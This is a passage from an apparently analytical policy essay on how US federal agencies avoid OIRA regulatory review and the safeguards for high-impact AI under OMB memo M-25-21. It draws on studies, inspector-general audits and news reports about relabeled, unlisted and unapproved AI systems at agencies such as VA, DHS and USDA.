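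Nou describes a less obvious method, which is to submit a poorly explained analysis. OIRA's staff then have to spend the review period working out what the agency assumed, and have less time to discuss whether it chose the best option. An agency can also protect its decision by doing excellent research, which benefits the public and which OIRA would need its own experts to dispute.

Agencies also settle many disputes in informal talks before submission, where they can accept the changes they mind least. Both the agency and OIRA have reason to prefer this, because the agency avoids a dispute on the record and OIRA avoids a long review.

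### Stopping at nine people

Under the PRA, the easiest way for an agency to avoid review, and months of waiting, is to question nine people instead of ten. It can also avoid review by dropping the survey.

How much an agency loses by questioning only nine people depends on what it wants to know. If a form confuses one user in five, there is an 87 percent chance that it will confuse at least one of nine people who try it. But nine answers are too few to show reliably how common a problem is. If three of nine veterans report trouble getting an appointment, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 70 percent. An agency studying an industry with a dozen large firms, however, may lose little by questioning nine of them.

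Nobody seems to have counted the surveys that agencies have dropped or cut to nine people. Counting them would be difficult because a survey that an agency never proposes leaves no record.

### Rules that changed category

There is more evidence of avoidance for regulations. *OIRA Avoidance* examined how three agencies had first categorized the rules that OIRA reviewed as economically significant between 2000 and October 2010. The table shows how many of these rules would otherwise have escaped review because the agency had put them in a lower category or left their category undetermined.

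| Agency | Economically significant rules | First listed lower or undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | 78 | 16 (21%) |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Department of the Interior | 22 | 4 (18%) |

The Interior Department's yearly rules on hunting migratory birds never changed category. The department's four rules that did concerned oil and gas royalties, oil shale, offshore energy and abandoned mines, which are much more controversial. At the EPA, five of the 11 rules reviewed in 2001 had moved to a higher category, just as a new administration was taking over.

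This pattern could reflect deliberate avoidance or honest mistakes, since an agency's first estimate is often rough and a rule can grow while the agency writes it. The EPA overrated only five of its 78 rules, but the sample exaggerates the gap between underrating and overrating because it includes rules that moved up into the top category and misses many that moved down before review. It also misses any rule that OIRA never caught.

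Two former heads of OIRA explained the pattern differently. Arbuckle thought agencies acted strategically, while Sally Katzen, who ran the office from 1993 to 1998, attributed most cases to miscalculation. When her staff checked the pending rules in 1993, most were either well under the $100 million threshold or hundreds of millions over it. This is weak evidence against avoidance, because the pieces of a split rule would also be well under the threshold.

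Cost estimates clustered just below $100 million would be stronger evidence of avoidance. Dharmapala (2022) found similar clustering among companies. Many important US securities rules apply only to firms with at least $75 million of shares held by outsiders. Firms did not cluster just below that line from 1993 to 2002, but they did after Congress added stricter rules in 2002.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test of agencies' estimates, but recent changes to the threshold would make a good one possible. The threshold rose to $200 million in April 2023 and returned to $100 million in 2025, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Economically significant rules*. If agencies lower their estimates to stay under the threshold, a cluster of estimates just below $100 million should have disappeared in 2023 and come back in 2025.

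### Agencies under heavier scrutiny

The agencies OIRA watches most closely should issue fewer large rules if review discourages them from regulating or if they split large rules to avoid it. Only splitting should also lead them to issue more small rules. Acs and Cameron (2013), in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and "OIRA Avoidance"*, tested both predictions. They counted the new rules that 25 agencies proposed from 1995 to 2010 and calculated the share of each agency's major rules that OIRA had reviewed.

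A president who wants strict review also tends to appoint agency heads who want fewer rules. To separate the effect of review from the effect of appointments, Acs and Cameron compared 18 agencies whose rules OIRA could review with seven independent commissions whose rules it could not. The president appointed the commissions' members too.

Acs and Cameron found no sign that review discouraged large rules. The Bush administration reviewed the EPA and the Education Department especially closely, and neither proposed fewer economically significant rules as a result. Smaller rules became less common under Bush, but they attribute this to his appointees.

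The evidence on splitting was mixed. Closely watched agencies issued more small rules, as would be expected if they were splitting large ones, but they did not issue significantly fewer large rules. The increase in small rules was also not statistically significant when Acs and Cameron left out rules with legal deadlines, or when they measured OIRA's scrutiny in the previous Congress. They concluded that there was no clear evidence of avoidance.

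The study could easily have missed a modest effect. An average agency proposed only about two economically significant rules in each two-year Congress, and the margin of error on the estimated fall was more than twice the estimate. Acs and Cameron also point out that a count of rules can't show whether an agency made a rule cheaper because it expected OIRA to object. It also can't show when an agency issued guidance instead of a rule.

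Another weakness is that the counts come from the Unified Agenda, a list published twice a year in which agencies describe their own planned rules, so any rule an agency left off is missing from the study. Nou and Stiglitz (2016), in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure*, matched the Agenda against 65,833 proposed rules published from 1983 to 2014 and estimated that agencies had listed only about 28 percent of them in advance.

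Many of the missing rules were routine, such as orders to fix a fault in one type of aircraft. But agencies had also failed to list about 30 percent of the proposed rules that were significant enough for OIRA to review. One of these was the EPA's 2009 proposal to find that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Since OIRA had seen the significant rules, leaving them off the list kept them from Congress and the public.

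Nou and Stiglitz think some of this was deliberate. When the president's party did not control both houses of Congress, agencies listed about four percentage points fewer of their rules in advance. The drop was about seven points for rules longer than 5,000 words, and also about seven points immediately after the Republicans' surprise victory in the November 1994 elections.

They found no such effect for the President. Agencies whose political leanings differed from his were no more likely to leave rules off the list than agencies that shared them. This result is more relevant to OIRA, and it suggests that agencies either don't try to hide rules from the White House or don't think it would work. The measure of political leanings was crude, though, because it relied on one set of expert ratings for all 30 years.

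### Dealing with OIRA year after year

*Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (Mendelson and Wiener, 2014) lists 12 ways to avoid review. Mendelson and Wiener suspect that the best-known ones, such as splitting rules and issuing guidance, work less well than critics fear, because agencies deal with OIRA repeatedly. In May 1993 Katzen learned from the *Washington Post* that the Agriculture Department planned a rule on meat and poultry labels that would clearly cost far more than $100 million. OIRA told the department to withdraw the rule or submit it, and the department promptly submitted it.

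The risk of getting caught can deter an agency from hiding a rule if it has many more to submit. Suppose hiding a rule saves the agency 78 days, the average length of a review in 2025. Suppose also that OIRA has a 30 percent chance of finding out, and that if it does, it takes an extra 30 days over every later rule from that agency. Hiding the rule then adds an expected nine days to the review of each later rule, so the agency saves time overall only if it expects to submit eight or fewer. Officials who are about to leave office have less reason to worry about these delays.

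Agencies also have reasons to cooperate. Arbuckle noticed that they were careful not to understate the significance of too many rules, because they wanted OIRA to trust them. The analysis that OIRA demands can help an agency defend a rule in court or before Congress.

Mendelson and Wiener cite a less reassuring finding by Connor Raso, a legal scholar, that agencies sometimes avoided other analyses the law required. He inferred that they did this more often when a lawsuit was unlikely. Courts cannot enforce OIRA review, so little deters an agency from avoiding it except the prospect of dealing with OIRA again. Raso had earlier concluded that critics overstated how often agencies used guidance to escape public comment.

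Some avoidance is lawful and sensible. Courts generally let agencies choose between writing a rule and deciding cases one at a time, and guidance is a quicker way to clear up a small point. Mendelson and Wiener think the best policy would tolerate some avoidance, because stopping all of it would be too burdensome.

Around 2010, 22 OIRA staff reviewed about 600 rules a year, so each person handled roughly one every two weeks. Agencies were issuing about 4,000 rules a year, and reviewing them all would have left each person less than a day and a half per rule. Agencies might respond to closer review of guidance by relying on enforcement cases and court settlements, which are harder for OIRA to detect.

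Spot checks would take less work. If OIRA examined 100 randomly chosen rules that agencies had labeled as not significant, its workload would rise by about a sixth. If 1 percent of those labels were wrong, it would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one mislabeled rule. Repeating this every year would also produce an estimate of how many rules wrongly avoid review, which no study has yet provided.

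### How much escaped, and how much of it was dangerous

The three agencies in *OIRA Avoidance* had underrated or not yet rated 23 of 110 large rules, and OIRA caught all 23. How many others it missed is unknown. If OIRA catches nine in ten such rules, two or three others escaped, or about 2 percent of all large rules. If it catches half, another 23 escaped, or 17 percent. The lower figure is more plausible, because a rule that costs companies more than $100 million a year is hard to hide. The share of large rules that escape review is therefore probably well below 20 percent. No comparable data exist for guidance, court settlements or abandoned surveys, where avoidance is easier and may be much more common.

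Little of the known avoidance hid a serious danger. Most of the rules in these examples placed duties on companies, so the main risk of skipping review was needless expense. If OIRA would have weakened or delayed a safety standard, avoiding review may even leave the people the standard protects better off. Guidance that loosens a safety rule, as the FDA's did for clinical software in January 2026, is more worrying. The harm from abandoned surveys is harder to see, because an agency that never asks claimants about a form may not learn that the form is keeping eligible people from applying.

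## Where AI risk goes when approval is slow or costly

Agencies have found ways around OIRA review, and they can get around the federal AI rules in some new ways. M-25-21 requires safeguards for high-impact AI, so an agency can avoid them by classifying a system as lower-impact, obtaining a waiver, calling the system a pilot or leaving it off the inventory. AI can also reach an agency through software it already owns, and employees can use outside tools or keep using old ones.

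An AI system in a coverage gap has been diverted only if review pushed it there. Diversion raises total harm only if the system does more damage in the gap than it would have done without the rule. The table shows how strong the evidence is on each point.

| Route | Does it happen? | Did review cause it? | Is it more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower label | Yes, at several agencies | Probably, in some cases | Probably, for chat tools used on patients; otherwise unknown |
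| Waiver | Hardly ever, on the public record | Yes, by definition | No sign of it |
| Pilot status | At least one doubtful case | Possibly | Unknown |
| Missing from inventory | Very often | Mostly not | Unknown |
| AI inside existing software | Often | Mostly not | Depends on the use |
| Staff using unapproved tools | Probably, but official audits don't count it | Unknown | Probably, where private data are involved |
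| Old systems kept in use | Some | Little evidence | Depends on the old system |

### Lower labels

In 2024 agencies flagged 351 AI uses as affecting people's rights or safety, or 16.5 percent of all the uses they reported. In 2025, the first year of the high-impact label, they flagged 445, or 12.3 percent, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies may have been giving risky systems lower labels, but the total number of reported uses also grew by 69 percent, partly because of changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the flagged share fell from about 16.6 percent to 14 percent, so NASA accounts for more than a third of the drop.

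Brookings also matched more than 1,000 individual uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of the 207 that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, while only eight others gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Even if agencies had relabeled all 32 to escape the safeguards, that would be 15 percent of the flagged systems, a little below the 20 percent diversion rate in the worked calculation. The true share is probably lower, because the rule had changed in the meantime. The Biden administration's test covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome, not only AI that was the principal basis for it. A tool that sorts threats for an FBI field office influences what agents look at first, but it may not be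 the principal basis for anything they do.

Agencies also put 110 uses in a new category, for AI that they presumed to be high-impact but then decided was not. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) put none of its uses there. The VA accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, so the rest of the government has 230 high-impact uses and all 110 in the new category. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the principal-basis test is "extremely narrow". Friedler, who worked on the Biden rules, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. That question is easier to answer, but it would bring back many harmless tools, which was the complaint about mail sorting.

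The best sign that the rule itself led agencies to change some labels comes from around its deadline of April 3, 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that in April the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Energy Department removed it from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory. Both changes exempted the systems from the safeguards. They may also have been correct, since an office assistant doesn't usually decide people's rights. Officials facing a deadline have reason to recheck labels they applied too cautiously, but also to drop labels that have become burdensome.

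The changes at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) are harder to judge. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the January and July versions of the department's inventory. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and had deleted what it previously wrote about the safeguards. The department did explain why it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, describing it as an advanced search function. An airport screening aid called Answer Engine moved the other way.

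### Two labels for the same job

VA's chat tools are the most detailed case of a doubtful label. The department gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them use both with patient information. It is also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical visits and drafts the notes. VA labels the scribe high-impact, so the department has to test and monitor it. VA did not give the chat tools that label, although clinicians also use them to draft notes.

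The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspector general rejected the comparison because the tools write new text that can end up in a patient's record, while a search engine finds existing pages.

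VA doesn't generally avoid the high-impact label, which it gives to 59 percent of its AI uses. With the chat tools, though, the burden of the safeguards seems to have mattered. Leaders told the inspectors that they had put quick access to the tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight", which is close to the wording of M-25-21. This is the strongest evidence that the burden of review affected how an agency treated an AI system. VA would probably have given its staff chat tools under any rule, but it might have restricted their clinical use or tested it first.

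The danger is plausible, though nobody has measured it at VA. The VA Office of Inspector General cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5 percent of sentences were false or made up. The study rated 44 percent of those errors, or about seven per 1,000 sentences, as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. At that rate, if errors fall at random, about 18 percent of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one major error. Clinicians will catch some of them, and VA's tools may do better or worse than those in the study. The scribe can make the same mistakes, but VA has a system for noticing them.

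VA's patient safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI in any of them. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA can't tell which notes a chat tool wrote. An official at VA's patient safety center told the inspectors that staff might report what happened to the patient without recognizing that AI contributed. VA has agreed to write rules for clinical use and to track AI-related incidents, with a target date of April 2027.

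Auditors at other agencies have found labels that nobody had properly checked. As described earlier, the Small Business Administration's managers decided that a fraud-detection pilot was not high-impact, and their inspector general disagreed. The Agriculture Department (USDA) Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reviewed eight of the department's AI uses whose descriptions suggested a high impact, and found that the department had not carried out or documented the required assessments. Some of the eight may well be harmless, but the department had no record showing which.

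### Few waivers, and a long-running pilot

Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary, which should make waivers the easiest route to count, but FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories don't mention them. It describes one waiver in use, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department's Chief AI Officer waived the tool's independent review, although the department doesn't classify the tool as high-impact and so didn't need a waiver.

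Langevin compared four agencies' compliance plans. The Labor Department and the small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., expected to grant no waivers. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had any, so the number of hidden waivers could be zero or dozens. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* reports that agencies could also ask OMB for more time to comply under the Biden administration's rules, but it doesn't report how many did.

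The small number of waivers doesn't show that agencies are meeting the requirements. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Most agencies had published their inventories before the April deadline, so they may have since filled some of the gaps. But a waiver takes more work than leaving a box blank, so few officials will bother with waivers if blanks have no consequences.

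Pilot status offers a broader exemption, and one use of it looks doubtful. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a tool that captures and analyzes license plates, which DHS says became operational in September 2025. By July 2026, FedScoop reports, the agency had relabeled the tool as a pilot and deleted the entries on its safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". The inventory includes no reason for the change. The agency may have cut the tool back to a small, temporary trial, or it may have changed only the label. If only the label changed, the risk is the same and the public can no longer check it.

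Around the April deadline, VA moved four high-impact systems out of "deployed" status, either retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage. If it stopped using them, the rule worked as intended. VA's inventory then listed 90 deployed high-impact systems, so about 125 of its 215 high-impact uses were in development, on trial or retired. Many of the 125 will later need the full safeguards, and the number that stay in trials for years would be a good measure of how often systems avoid the safeguards this way.

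### Systems missing from the inventories

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) found that nearly half of agencies had published no inventory, based on a search of agencies' websites in late 2022. The share depends on which agencies the requirement covered, which the executive order left unclear. It was 76 percent (168 of 220) counting each sub-agency separately, and 57 percent among the 37 largest parent agencies. People usually quote the lowest figure, 47 percent.

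Some of these agencies may have had no AI to report, but others did. The Department of Housing and Urban Development published an empty inventory, although an earlier study for ACUS had found AI in use there.

Diversion can't explain much of this. In 2022 agencies had to list their AI, but high-impact systems didn't yet face anything like today's safeguards, so an agency gained little by hiding one. Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of expertise, staff and committed leaders, along with vague instructions about who had to report what. The Small Business Administration, for example, had deployed a machine-learning tool against loan fraud by 2021, before there were any safeguards to avoid. Yet it published no inventories from 2021 through 2024, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* (2026).

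Agencies that do publish AI inventories leave tools out. An earlier GAO audit found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies. In March 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the Internal Revenue Service's inventory was incomplete. The missing entries included tools to help build criminal cases, which officials said they had contracted for, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*. Mistakes in criminal cases can do serious harm, so some of the omitted tools are high-stakes. GAO thought better processes and internal communication would fix the omissions, which suggests disorganization rather than concealment.

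FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Justice Department withholds some inventory entries, citing legal restrictions on sharing information. Other entries are late. ICE used a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory listed it as in operation. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the new entry, which names the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them, but that information is much less useful a year after officers started relying on the tool.

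### AI that arrives in an update

Neither of VA's chat tools could search the web during the inspectors' review. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat, which may make answers more current but may also bring unreliable pages into clinical work. The product's name stayed the same, so an approval tied to the product would have continued to cover it even though it now works differently.

Vendors add AI to software for all their customers, so most of these additions would happen even without federal review. In 2025 some agencies began listing commercial AI separately, including features built into Adobe programs and iPhones. OMB lets agencies consolidate their reports of widely used commercial AI, so they don't have to describe the same office assistant hundreds of times. But the risk depends on what people do with the assistant, and a list of products may not show whether they use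 it to summarize meeting minutes or a patient's history.

Review could still strengthen the trend. If a new product needs months of approval and a new feature in an old product needs none, a manager has a reason to choose the feature even if the new product is more accurate. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 reported uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies may prefer an existing supplier to avoid approvals, but the figure is equally consistent with nearly everybody already having Microsoft Office. Comparing agencies with fast and slow approval processes would help separate the two explanations.

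In response to its inspector general, USDA promised to develop a process by the end of 2026 for finding AI that has been added to systems that already have a security authorization. Until then, an authorization may cover AI features that nobody assessed.

### Tools nobody approved

The USDA Office of Inspector General warns about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the IT department's approval or oversight. It lists data leaks and unauthorized access to sensitive information among the dangers, but doesn't estimate how many employees use AI this way. AI inventories don't show the number either, because they rely on project owners to report their projects, and an employee who pastes a file into a public chatbot is unlikely to report it.

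Restrictions may encourage employees to use outside chatbots, but so does convenience, and some people would use a favorite chatbot whatever their employer provided. Agencies have reduced one motive by supplying their own tools. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. If slow approval was driving people to outside tools, use of those tools should have fallen after the rollouts. An agency could check this cheaply by giving the approved tool to randomly chosen offices first and counting visits to public chatbots from each office's network. That count would miss people using their own phones.

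An approved tool can also raise total use. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees put work files into a public chatbot. After the agency provides its own tool, 100 still do so and 600 use the approved one. Total risk falls only if the approved tool is less than a third as risky per user as the public one. The agency should be able to meet that threshold easily for privacy, because it controls the data. Accuracy may be harder, because both tools can invent facts and the approved one carries the agency's endorsement.

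VA's experience fits this pattern. Its main AI discussion channel had 10,997 active users over 90 days. VA gave staff tools they may use with patient information, so they had less reason to paste a veteran's record into a public website. It also held training sessions on using the tools in health care, and staff then used them for clinical work that VA had never tested them for. VA's hospitals and program offices can also develop or buy AI without formal approval from its central AI teams.

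### Old systems kept in use

Under M-25-21, AI that was already in use has to meet the same safeguards as new AI. In 2026, ICE retired Hurricane Score, a model it had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people in immigration proceedings were to disappear before their cases ended. ICE didn't explain why, and Wirtschafter guessed that the model hadn't helped as intended. The rule may have contributed by making the agency justify an old tool. But in the same period, the Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool that detected people in distress in the water. If that tool worked and the Coast Guard dropped it because of the paperwork, the rule made people in distress in the water less safe.

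Most old processes fall outside a pre-approval rule for AI because they use no AI. Air pollution law has a similar gap. From the 1970s, federal rules set strict emission limits for new American power plants but exempted most existing ones unless their owners made major changes. This made new plants more expensive relative to old ones, so owners had reason to keep old, dirtier plants running longer.

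Pre-approval can slow the replacement of an older system and still reduce total harm. Suppose an old benefits system wrongly flags 1,000 people a year. A new AI system would wrongly flag 500 a year without review and 200 a year after review. Either way, it would be retired five years from now. Without review, it wrongly flags 2,500 people over the five years. If review delays the launch by one year, the old system wrongly flags 1,000 people during that year and the new one 800 over the next four, for a total of 1,800. Review does more harm than good only if the delay exceeds about 22 months, or 37.5 percent of the five years. For a power plant with a 30-year life and the same relative rates of harm, the limit would be about 11 years.

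The result depends on how much review improves the new system. If review only lowered the figure from 500 to 450, any delay longer than about five and a half months would leave the public worse off. Review that finds few faults therefore has to be fast, especially when the process being replaced is bad.

### Is weak enforcement the real cause?

Agencies ignoring rules when nobody checks is a simpler explanation than diversion for much of the evidence. USDA has required a security authorization for every computer system since at least 2014. Its inspector general found that 73 of the 82 AI uses in operation (89 percent) had started without one. Nobody stopped them from running. Slow approvals may have tempted some teams to skip the step, but the inspector general says this happened because the department put adopting AI ahead of security and governance.

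The April deadline was loosely enforced too. Afterward, NASA's only high-impact system still had no completed independent review, and the only high-impact system EPA had in use did not meet all the requirements. Homeland Security didn't update its inventory until July, so outsiders don't know whether its high-impact tools had the required safeguards between April and July.

Agencies also comply more often when the White House pays attention. Wang and colleagues found that only 12 percent of the agencies covered by a 2019 order published the AI plans it required, whereas 86 percent of large agencies published compliance plans or statements about their AI under the Biden administration's 2024 memo. The memo had clearer instructions as well as more pressure behind it. The following year, FedScoop (2025) found roughly 20 compliance plans across 22 agencies around the time they were due. However,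 publishing a plan is much easier than testing a system.

Staff shortages are a third explanation. Rudolf Rojas, a USDA technology official, said that budget and staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking the AI's work (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position would struggle to apply the safeguards even if its systems were approved quickly.

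If agencies are dodging review, the missing and relabeled systems should be mostly the risky ones, and more should go missing as deadlines approach. If nobody is checking, harmless systems should be missing about as often as risky ones, whether or not a deadline is near. The 2022 inventories and USDA's missing authorizations fit a lack of checking. The relabeling around April 2026 and VA's reasons for leaving its chat tools unlabeled fit agencies dodging review.

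Stricter enforcement could therefore increase diversion. Agencies that find the safeguards burdensome can often leave them undone now. If OMB made that harder, some would comply and others would try harder to get a lower risk label or keep their systems in indefinite pilots. USDA will provide a test, because it plans to require a checklist for every technology purchase, which its Chief AI Officer or a delegate will approve or deny. Most teams will probably go through the checks if they take days, but if they take months, the inspector general should look for a rise in purchases whose descriptions leave out the AI.
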